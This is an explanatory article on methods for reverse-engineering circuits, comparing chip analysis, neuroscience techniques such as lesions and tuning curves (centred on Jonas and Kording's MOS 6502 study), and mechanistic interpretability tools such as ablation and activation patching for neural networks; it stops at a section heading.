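# Neuroscience and electrical engineering methods for reverse-engineering circuits, and their use on neural networks

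## What does it take to reverse-engineer a circuit?

Reverse engineering means finding out how a device works by examining it, without its maker's plans. Electrical engineers do this with computer chips, for example to check for tampering or security flaws. Neuroscientists do something similar with brains, which never had plans. In the past decade or so, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have begun to do it with artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind present-day AI. Some of their methods came from neuroscience or electronics, while others resemble older methods but were developed separately.

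### Chips

A digital chip consists of transistors, which work as switches. The voltage on one of a transistor's three terminals determines whether current flows between the other two. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which turns binary inputs (0 or 1) into a binary output according to a fixed table. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

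Gates in turn combine to form adders. The smallest, the half adder, adds two binary digits, A and B. It needs two outputs because 1 + 1 is 2, which is written 10 in binary, with a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1.

| A | B | Sum | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A half adder, which adds two binary digits, can be built from five NAND gates. One gate computes N = NAND(A, B). A second computes NAND(N, N), which is the carry. The other three compute the sum digit, NAND(NAND(A, N), NAND(B, N)). A full adder also takes a carry from the column to its right, so eight full adders in a row can add two eight-digit binary numbers, or bytes. A register is a group of memory circuits that holds a byte from one step to the next.

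*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a processor is built from these parts. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers. A decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals, which switch on the adder and route the result to its destination. The paper's example, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, has 3,510 transistors of a single type, while large modern chips have billions.

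A netlist is the complete list of a chip's gates or transistors and the wires between them. In a netlist, the half adder appears as five NAND gates and their connections, with no label identifying them as an adder and no boundary separating them from the other gates. Engineers call such an unlabelled netlist a "sea of gates". The task is then to recover the abstractions that design and manufacture removed, according to *SoK*, a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026).

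### Neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Units stand in layers, and Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write a whole layer as one equation:

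rₗ = f(Wₗ rₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

Here rₗ is the list of activations in layer l, Wₗ is the table of weights from the layer below, bₗ is the list of biases, and f is the simple function. Often f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Two such units can implement the half adder. The first has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, so its activation is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise, which is the carry. The second has the same weights and no bias, so its activation is A + B. An output that subtracts twice the first activation from the second gives 0, 1, 1, 0 down the four rows of the table, which is the sum digit.

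In practice, the weights come from training instead, which starts with random values. An algorithm runs the network on some examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is the weights and biases, L is the loss, and η is the step size. After many repetitions, the network can perform the task without anyone having written down how it does so.

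Most language models are transformers, which process text as a row of positions, roughly one per word. Each position has a residual stream, a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Components called attention heads copy information from some positions to others. For example, to continue the text "The capital of France is", the network has to produce the next word from the residual stream at "is", but the most important word is "France", one position earlier. An attention head can copy information about France to the position of "is".

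### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps, which they take to be the same for an engine, a piece of software and a neural network. The researcher breaks the object into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests those hypotheses. If the tests fail, either the hypotheses were wrong or the researcher divided the object in the wrong places, and must go back to an earlier step.

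An engineer with the netlist of an unknown chip might group the five NAND gates together because they have many wires among themselves and few to anything else. The engineer then guesses that the group is a half adder and tries all four input combinations. If the group had wrongly left out the gate that computes the carry, the remaining four would still produce a correct sum digit. An engineer who checked only that output would conclude that the circuit tests whether A and B differ, which is true of those four gates but misses that they are part of an adder.

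A description of a part should ideally cover both what activates it and what its activity leads to. Neuroscience's classic tools for these are, respectively, the tuning curve and the lesion study. A tuning curve plots a component's average response against one property of the input, such as the angle of a line on a screen. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular angle. When they rotated an image, one unit's response gradually faded as the unit for the next angle responded more strongly, and together the units covered the full circle. A lesion is damage to part of a brain or chip, and a lesion study is a test of what the system can no longer do without that part. Lesioning a neural network is usually called ablation.

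Sharkey and colleagues think their field has been careless about the last step and has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A researcher who looks for a common theme among the inputs that most strongly activate a component will usually find one, even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in the network's activations. Besides sounding plausible, a good description should predict activations on new inputs or the effect of an ablation that nobody has tried yet.

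A stricter test is to build a replacement. Olah and colleagues set weights by hand according to their account of how the curve units work, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. Jonas and Kording mention the same standard for brains, that we understand a region when we can describe its inputs, outputs and transformation so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. But even a perfect replacement doesn't show what sort of account its builder has, since someone could copy the five gates wire for wire without noticing that they add.

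### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and what steps it takes to get from input to output. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

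For an adder, the computational level is the theory of addition, which maps pairs of numbers to their sum. Why addition is the right operation depends on where the adder is used. In a cash register, Marr's own example, it is right because the bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, and because buying nothing should cost nothing. At the algorithmic level, the adder represents numbers in binary and adds them column by column from right to left, carrying a 1 whenever a column overflows. At the implementation level, the adder consists of NAND gates made of transistors, with low and high voltages representing 0 and 1.

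The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with pencil and paper may carry out the same algorithm as the chip, and two chips can compute identical sums by different algorithms. In a ripple-carry adder, each column needs the carry from the column before, so a 32-bit addition can take 65 gate delays. A carry-lookahead adder computes the carries ahead of time and finishes sooner. Both adders produce the same output for every input, so telling them apart requires another measurement, such as how long they take.

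A netlist therefore fully describes a circuit's implementation but leaves the other two levels unexplained. Much the same is true of a neural network's weights. They are numbers in a program that can run on different hardware, but interpretability researchers usually treat units and weights as the bottom level and ignore the chips. Human intuition can also mislead researchers when they try to connect the levels. A researcher who knows that a network adds will look for carrying, but Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that did a form of addition with Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Marr's levels, roughly, to sort research on explaining language models.

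### Easier than a brain

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In* and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), that lists six ways his work is easier than a neuroscientist's.

Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and the recordings are noisy. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit's activation exactly on millions of inputs, and collect more data as needed. They can also read every weight, whereas neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons connect to which, and that map still lacks the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits.

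Many image networks also reuse the same weights at every place in the image, which leaves far fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly, so the patterns that appear are ones that raised its activation. They can also ablate a unit, or fix its activation at a chosen value, without surgery. Neuroscientists soon lose access to a neuron they report, and their colleagues never had access to it, but anyone who downloads InceptionV1 can study the same car detector, unit 447 in layer 4c.

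Not all of this applies to the AI systems of 2026. The figure of 1,000 units is for one part of an image network from the 2010s, and a large language model has far too many components for anyone to study one by one. Researchers can share a network only if its developer publishes the weights, and the leading American laboratories mostly do not publish them for their strongest models. But anyone who has the weights still has the main advantages of complete recordings, known connections, and exactly repeatable experiments, whatever the network's size. Olah made the case again to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference in Lisbon. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an account by a neuroscientist who attended and agreed, part of the argument was that if researchers cannot figure out language models, they probably cannot figure out the brain either.

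### Harder than a chip

A chip has all of these advantages too, at least once engineers have its netlist and can simulate it. It also has the advantage that people designed it. They designed it in terms of adders and registers, so an engineer who looks for these parts will find some. Researchers have no similar list of parts to expect in a trained network. In the talk *Interpretability*, Batson (2026), another Anthropic researcher, compares trained networks to biological systems, full of accidents of their own history, and adds that the field lacks a strong theory of why particular structures form.

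Even the obvious parts of a neural network are often hard to describe simply. A NAND gate may be used by thousands of programs, but one short table describes what it does in all of them. Many units have no such description because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether a subtle shared property might explain this and found none. Attention heads and biological neurons can also be polysemantic.

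The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more properties than it has numbers to represent them with because few of the properties are present at any one time. For example, an activation vector of two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on paper, can represent three properties if their directions are 120 degrees apart. One can read a property's strength by projecting the arrow onto that property's direction and counting negative results as 0. If only one property is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is exact. If two are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead, so the readings are less accurate when properties occur together. At least one of the vector's two numbers changes with all three properties, so anyone who studied that number alone would call it polysemantic.

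Researchers call such a direction a feature, and the usual way to look for features is dictionary learning. Its most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them 0, and then rebuilds x from f. A typical version minimises

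‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, no fᵢ is negative, and λ sets the price of using many entries at once. Each entry of f has a direction attached to it, the one it contributes to x̂, and these directions are the candidate features. The technique has spread well beyond chatbots: *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses it to find features in models of antibodies and to steer what those models generate.

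Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million candidate features, the model did only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary was therefore missing something important. The features also depend on the text used to find them. Dictionaries built from general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those built from chat transcripts have one. This is a problem for a method that many hoped would find a network's basic parts, which should not change with the choice of text.

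The first of the three steps is still unsettled for neural networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis built on the wrong parts will fail, and proposes using products of two vectors as the parts, with one vector for an item and the other for the role it plays. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) doubts that there is a single right way to divide a network, since biologists describe the same organism at several levels without declaring one of them the true one. That seems right, and the adder is an example, but some divisions are still better than others. Grouping only four of the adder's five gates into a part is worse than grouping all five. We can be confident of this for a chip because people already know how it works, which is why Jonas and Kording chose one to test the methods of neuroscience.

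## What did neuroscience methods find in a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording took their idea from *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, an essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002). Lazebnik followed a schoolteacher's advice to test a method on a problem with a known solution. He imagined biologists trying to fix an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts, roughly the number of molecules in a complex cell signalling pathway.

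The biologists buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, and they name the long metal object at its end the Most Important Component. A rival finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and the laboratories argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs. Both objects are evidently aerials. The biologists' observations are all correct, but none of them has learned what an aerial does.

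Lazebnik tests understanding by asking whether the biologists can repair the radio. They can replace a visibly burnt-out part by copying a working radio. They probably can't repair a radio in which several adjustable parts are out of tune, because a mistuned part looks the same as a tuned one and has the same connections. An engineer could, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, so an engineer can calculate what the circuit should do and recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar radio.

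### A chip with three behaviours

A radio is much simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording wanted a more complex machine that people still understood completely. The Visual6502 project had already dissolved the packaging of several MOS 6502 chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out the netlist from the images. A simulator based on this netlist gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

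Jonas and Kording used three video games in place of an animal's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and didn't include the hardware for the controls, so the chip started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds without a player. They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse a brain, hoping the results would point towards an engineer's description of the processor, from transistors up to instructions.

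Neuroscientists with a wiring diagram often look for cell types, which are groups of neurons with similar connections. Jonas and Kording first tried this on the part of the chip that contains three registers, using an algorithm they had written earlier that groups components by what they connect to and at what distance. Some of the groups made sense. One contained the transistors that hold a 0 or 1 from one clock tick to the next. Two others consisted mostly of parts of inverters, the gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Another controlled when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

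But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local wiring and overall layout. They don't show how the processor works. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscience has few methods for getting from wiring to function. They don't conclude that wiring diagrams are useless, since they needed one to simulate the chip.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesion study, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

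| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Some of the 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who knew nothing else about the chip might call them Donkey Kong transistors and suppose that they handle something specific to that game.

With one of these transistors stuck on, Donkey Kong does not start and the other two games do, even though no part of the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The game is a list of instructions in memory, and the transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose that a stuck transistor spoils the carry from the adder's fourth column to its fifth. A game that needs this carry during its opening may crash, while a game that doesn't will start as usual. If Donkey Kong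 is the only one of the three that needs it, the transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that needs the same carry.

The other rows are also easy to misread. A transistor with no effect on the first frame may be essential a minute later. It may also be on nearly all the time already, so forcing it on changes little. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes a more informative experiment on the same simulated chip. The researchers perturbed each transistor and recorded the effects on the other transistors instead of on the game. One transistor in the clock circuit affected most of the chip. Another affected no other transistor at the moment of the test, despite its connections. The effects also depended on when the researchers perturbed the transistor.

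Jonas and Kording argue that the lesions could have produced more meaningful results if the task had isolated one operation, with the processor doing the same sum at every step. The chip would still have to fetch and decode the instruction to add, so an experimenter would want to compare addition with another operation, such as copying a number, and look for transistors that only addition needs. This is feasible on a chip because the experimenter can write any program, but Jonas and Kording consider it extremely difficult or impossible to find a behaviour that needs only one brain process. The experimenter must also know which operations to isolate, which is part of what the lesions were supposed to reveal.

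### Activity that looked like a brain's

The remaining analyses used only recorded activity. Each time a transistor switched from off to on, Jonas and Kording treated it as a spike, the brief pulse a neuron uses to signal.

To draw tuning curves, the researchers counted each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps and plotted the count against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak. Yet none of the five in the published examples is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The researchers suspect the tuning arose because the chip did different work at different stages of the game, while the display's brightness also changed.

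Jonas and Kording next looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were weakly correlated or uncorrelated, but the transistors switched on together in numbers that would be rare if they acted independently. The half adder shows how variables can depend on each other without pairwise correlation. If its inputs A and B are random, the sum digit is uncorrelated with either input, although the two together determine it completely. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in groups of neurons, and often hope that it will reveal how the neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact very simply and produce much the same statistics, so the pattern alone cannot reveal much about the interactions behind it.

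An electrode in a brain often picks up the summed activity of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this signal by averaging the switching of neighbouring transistors. The averages looked rather like brain recordings, with rhythms that differed from region to region. The strength of the averaged signals also fell with frequency in roughly the way some neuroscientists take as a sign of self-organised criticality, a state in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between order and disorder. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, and there is little reason to think that the 6502 is in such a state.

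With these averages they tried to work out which regions influence which, using Granger causality, a standard method for the purpose. It predicts a signal Y first from its own past and then from its own past together with that of another signal, X:

Yₜ = Σ aᵢ Yₜ₋ᵢ + error

Yₜ = Σ cᵢ Yₜ₋ᵢ + Σ bᵢ Xₜ₋ᵢ + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of both signals predicts Y clearly better than Y's past alone. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other regions' signals. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, which record, for example, whether the last result was 0. But in Donkey Kong they also wrongly found communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Nobody could have told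 which findings were correct without the netlist.

Granger causality measures whether one signal helps to predict another, which can happen without the first affecting the second, for example when a third signal drives both. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question-and-answer session with the two authors, Kording said that the statisticians who work on such methods know this, but that every experimentalist he had discussed the methods with wanted to interpret the results as causal.

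The last analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation, looks for a few underlying signals that could combine to produce many recorded ones. If X is a table of every transistor's activity at every time step, the method finds two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

‖X − WH‖²

W holds the underlying signals over time, and H holds how strongly each transistor follows each signal. Jonas and Kording extracted six signals. One closely followed the processor's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the line that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

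This was a success, since the 6502 does run on a two-phase clock. But they recognised these signals by comparing all six with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without that list, a researcher would have had to explain a very regular rhythm on a chip whose other rhythms meant nothing. Knowing that a processor has a clock, and that it both reads and writes, also explains little about how it executes an instruction.

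None of the analyses revealed the adder. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, and more data would not have helped. Jonas and Kording had similarly pointed out that someone who knows processors contain adders can search for one.

### Is a brain enough like a chip?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study even before its publication. When Jonas presented it at a workshop at MIT, some said they had had the same idea years ago, and others said he was attacking a straw man. He described the scene in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, where Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Sejnowski pointed out that brains vary in their responses, that other circuits can step in when one fails, and that learning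 changes the connections. Brains also evolved, whereas the 6502 was designed by a small team. In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, he proposed the reverse experiment of using a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals, on a brain. It would fail completely, although it works very well on chips, and nobody would blame the instrument for the failure.

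This is a fair reason not to infer from the chip that the methods must fail on brains, but several of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It responds identically every time, and its connections don't change. Jonas considers recovery after damage the biggest problem with lesion studies of complex animals, and the chip doesn't recover. The objection is also a weak defense of the analyses that gave brain-like results. If weak pairwise correlations and regional rhythms can arise in a 6502, a neuroscientist who finds them in a brain needs other evidence for any particular explanation.

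The most important difference Sejnowski raised is that a chip can run any number of programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". The blog SelfAwarePatterns (2017) applied this to the lesion study, arguing that damaging a 6502 to see whether it can still run Donkey Kong is like damaging a person's brain to see whether they can still play Donkey Kong. It suggested testing general abilities instead, since damage to a particular region of a person's brain often removes a particular ability. Jonas replied that nobody can be sure the brain has no software layer of its own. The blog's objection to using games is stronger than Jonas's reply, and its suggestion is close to Jonas and Kording's own remedy. But the objection does not apply to the misleading tuning curves, which would be just as misleading in a chip that could run only one program.

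Other critics thought the methods had not been tested fairly. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that Jonas and Kording left out direct stimulation. An experimenter could set the voltages at a transistor's terminals and soon learn that it is a switch, then stimulate a handful of transistors and recognise a gate, and then work up to an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, this might lead to a description that would satisfy an engineer. Neuroscientists do stimulate neurons, and Benster gives the example of a study of young zebrafish. The researchers found neurons whose activity correlated with swimming and destroyed small groups of them with a laser. The results varied, and destroying one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. The researchers then stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others responded. This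 approach would still be harder to carry out on a brain than on a chip, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording describe their study as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods. They report no case in which a surprising result led them to design another experiment, as it might in a laboratory. One colleague told Jonas that the paper showed only that he was a bad experimentalist. More often, colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used.

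### Neural networks as a test bed

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing the methods on trained neural networks, which are as accessible as the chip but more like a brain. Many neuroscientists think of a neuron as a simple input-output device, much like a unit in a network, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict some of the activity in the visual cortex of primates. The networks only need to produce data that meet a method's assumptions. They don't need to work as a brain does, just as neuroscientists can apply the same analysis to two species that solve a task differently. Researchers can also record and change everything in a network, so they cannot attribute a puzzling result to a part they failed to record.

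Some neuroscience methods do not fit neural networks well. Most networks respond identically whenever they receive the same input, so researchers must decide what noise to add before they can study noise correlations, the random variation that neurons share. Rhythms and local field potentials are also hard to reproduce in networks, so researchers cannot easily repeat that part of the chip study.

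The chip appealed to Jonas and Kording mainly because they already knew how it worked. Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing. This may have happened with the matrix factorisation, where Jonas and Kording chose six underlying signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and then interpreted them with their list of 25. Lindsay also worries that test systems with known answers tend to work in simple, tidy ways, so methods developed on them will find only the kinds of mechanism that people already expect.

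When the right answer isn't known, the test of a tool is whether its results hold up in further experiments. Lindsay ranks analyses that give no interpretable result lowest, and those that offer some intuition but don't suggest a next step just above them. Better analyses lead to a specific experiment, and the best lead to an experiment that confirms the prediction.

Lindsay illustrates this with a hypothetical test of demixed principal component analysis on a network that recognises handwritten digits despite several kinds of noise in the images. The tool splits a layer's activity into components and calculates how much of each varies with the digit and how much with the noise. If every component remains a mixture, the analysis has failed. If some components vary almost entirely with the noise, the researcher can rebuild the layer's activity without them. The network should then recognise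 digits more accurately, and if it does, the tool gets the top grade for that network. The researcher should choose the tools and networks in advance and report every outcome, because otherwise failures tend to go unpublished.

Researchers had already tested a few tools in a similar way. One was representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by which inputs each treats as alike. Lindsay cites work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues that used it on recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another. The results depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to their function. Certain features of how activity changed over time indicated the computation more consistently.

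An incomplete account of a circuit can still make successful predictions. An account of the half adder that left out the carry gate would get Lindsay's top grade if all the experiments concerned the sum digit. Someone who knew the whole circuit would notice the missing gate, which is one reason to also test methods on networks that researchers have built to work in a known way.

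## What does removing a component of a neural network show?

Researchers can lesion a neural network much as Jonas and Kording lesioned the microprocessor. They test the trained network on a set of examples, disable one component, and repeat the test. The difference is the component's ablation effect:

ablation effect = performance intact − performance ablated

If a network answers 90% of questions correctly when intact and 70% without one attention head, the head's ablation effect on those questions is 20 percentage points. A negative effect means the network did better without the component.

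A large effect shows that the component is necessary, meaning that the network does the task worse without it. It does not show that the component does the task alone. In the half adder, the gate that computes N is necessary for the carry, but another gate has to invert its output to produce the carry. To test whether a group of components is sufficient, a researcher disables everything else and checks whether the network can still do the task. The two gates together pass this test for the carry. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, look for groups that are both necessary and sufficient. A researcher who tests only for necessity can easily miss part of the mechanism, because removing a few components may ruin a task that also depends on many others.

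### Single and double dissociations

A lesion that harms one task much more than another produces a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the tasks use different parts of the system. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Walking uses the knee too, but running demands more of it.

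Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. Such a pair is called a double dissociation. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a classic example. Patient KT could read all regular and invented words, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers inferred that readers have one module that applies spelling rules and another that looks up whole words.

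Some pairs of opposite patterns don't support such an inference. Suppose that patient A scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while patient B scores 30% and 50%. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but B does worse than A on both. Both tasks may use the same system if it is more damaged in B and performance falls faster on task 1 than on task 2 as damage increases. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, researchers should check that each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks.

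Even then, the tasks may share components. Disabling the half adder's carry gate ruins the carry and leaves the sum digit intact. Disabling the sum digit's last gate does the opposite. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet both outputs use the gate that computes N. The lesions show only that each output needs something that the other does not. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports systematic lesions of a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically will not reveal a system's modules.

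In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut showed that a neural network can produce a double dissociation without a module for either task. He was interested in patients like CAV, who read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. His network had learned to read 40 words, such as "role" and "rope". It converted a word's letters into features of its meaning through a layer of intermediate units, then converted the meaning into sounds. Another group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected small errors.

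When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the intermediate units, the network mainly lost its ability to process abstract words, whereas removing connections to the clean-up units mainly affected concrete words. Yet both sets of connections helped to process every word. The results differed because Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the clean-up loop therefore helped more with concrete words, which depended less on the direct path from the letters.

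Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two sets of connections do contribute differently to abstract and concrete words. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the conclusion neuropsychologists usually want. They would have inferred a separate module for each kind of word, but the network had no such modules.

Random damage to a single pathway in Plaut's network could also produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues found the same in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They trained the network ten times from different starting weights, made ten copies of each trained network, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meaning. Most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the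 meaning units led only to deficits for concrete words.

Malharin and colleagues count fairly small imbalances as dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that such cases are just the two tails of a bell curve, which a single mechanism will produce if researchers examine enough damaged networks. The problem is worse in small networks, where one unit can matter a great deal. In Bullinaria's simulations, apparent double dissociations became single ones as he added units. Researchers who study large networks have less of a problem because they can make thousands of lesions and report all the results, whereas neuropsychologists tend to publish their most striking cases.

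### What to put in the component's place

A surgeon can remove tissue, but a unit in a running neural network must have some activation, so researchers remove a unit by replacing its activation with another value. The usual replacements are zero, the unit's mean activation over many inputs, and its activation on another input chosen at random. These replacements can give very different results.

Suppose a network has to answer yes to half of its inputs and no to the rest. It adds the activations of two units, *a* and *b*, and answers yes if the total is greater than 10. Unit *a* is always 10. Unit *b* is 1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no, so the intact network is always right.

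Setting *a* to zero makes the total 1 or −1, and setting *b* to zero makes it exactly 10. In both cases the network always answers no, and the ablation effect is 50 percentage points. But the mean of *a* is 10, so replacing *a* with its mean changes nothing.

| Replacement | Ablation effect of *a* | Ablation effect of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 points | 50 points |
| Mean | 0 points | 50 points |
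| Value on a random other input | 0 points | about 50 points |

Zero ablation shows what happens if the component contributes nothing, and this network does need the constant 10. Mean ablation shows how much the network depends on variation in the component's activation between inputs. Only this variation can carry information about the input, and *a* carries none. Mean ablation is therefore better here for finding where the network distinguishes yes from no.

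Another objection to zero ablation, from Hanna and colleagues, is that activations in real networks are seldom zero, so a zero may disrupt later layers simply because they never received one in training. Replacing an activation with its mean is usually less disruptive, but the mean can be unrealistic too. A unit that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, a value it never takes.

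Researchers can replace a component's activation with its activation on a random other input. This shows what happens when the component carries information about the wrong input. Some random inputs give nearly the original activation, so researchers need to average over many. The replacement is always an activation that the component really produces, but its combination with the other activations may be unusual, since the rest of the network continues to process the original input.

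### Activation patching

Activation patching also uses an activation from another input, but the researcher chooses that input to differ from the original in one respect. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the method as three runs of the network. For the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", the steps are:

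1. Run the network on the France prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Italy prompt, which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run it on the Italy prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the France prompt. Later components then compute as usual from the new value.

The researcher measures how far the patch moves the answer from Rome towards Paris. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a common measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Italy prompt, and −1 after the patch. The patch has then closed (−1 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 3/8 of the gap between the two prompts.

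The researcher repeats the third run for other components and positions. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the country's name, so patching the residual stream there has the same effect as typing "France" instead of "Italy". After the last layer, only the residual stream at "is" affects the next word. In between, attention heads must carry information about the country from one position to the other. Patching each head's output at "is" can show which heads carry it.

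Both prompts ask for a capital, so a component that responds only to the word "capital" has the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. Ablating it might well stop the network from answering "Paris", perhaps because the network now names a French river instead. Patching changes only what differs between the prompts, whereas ablation removes everything the component contributes, including its response to the country, its response to the word "capital", and any constant amount that later layers depend on. Patching therefore also helps with polysemantic components, because it leaves their responses to unrelated properties unchanged. To study the response to "capital", a researcher could pair the France prompt with "The language of France is".

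Patching a component from the France prompt into the Italy prompt tests whether its information about France is enough to bring back "Paris" when everything else comes from the Italy prompt. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, which tests whether the network needs that information to answer "Paris". The two tests may give different results if two heads carry the same information.

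Large models have too many units for a separate run on each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find out how each activation affects the output:

estimated effect = (activation on France − activation on Italy) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the Paris–Rome difference changes per small change in the activation. A unit therefore scores highly only if it responds differently to the two countries and the answer depends on it. The estimate assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change, which is often untrue. Hanna and colleagues use a more accurate version that calculates the gradient at several points between the two prompts.

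### Patching a single connection

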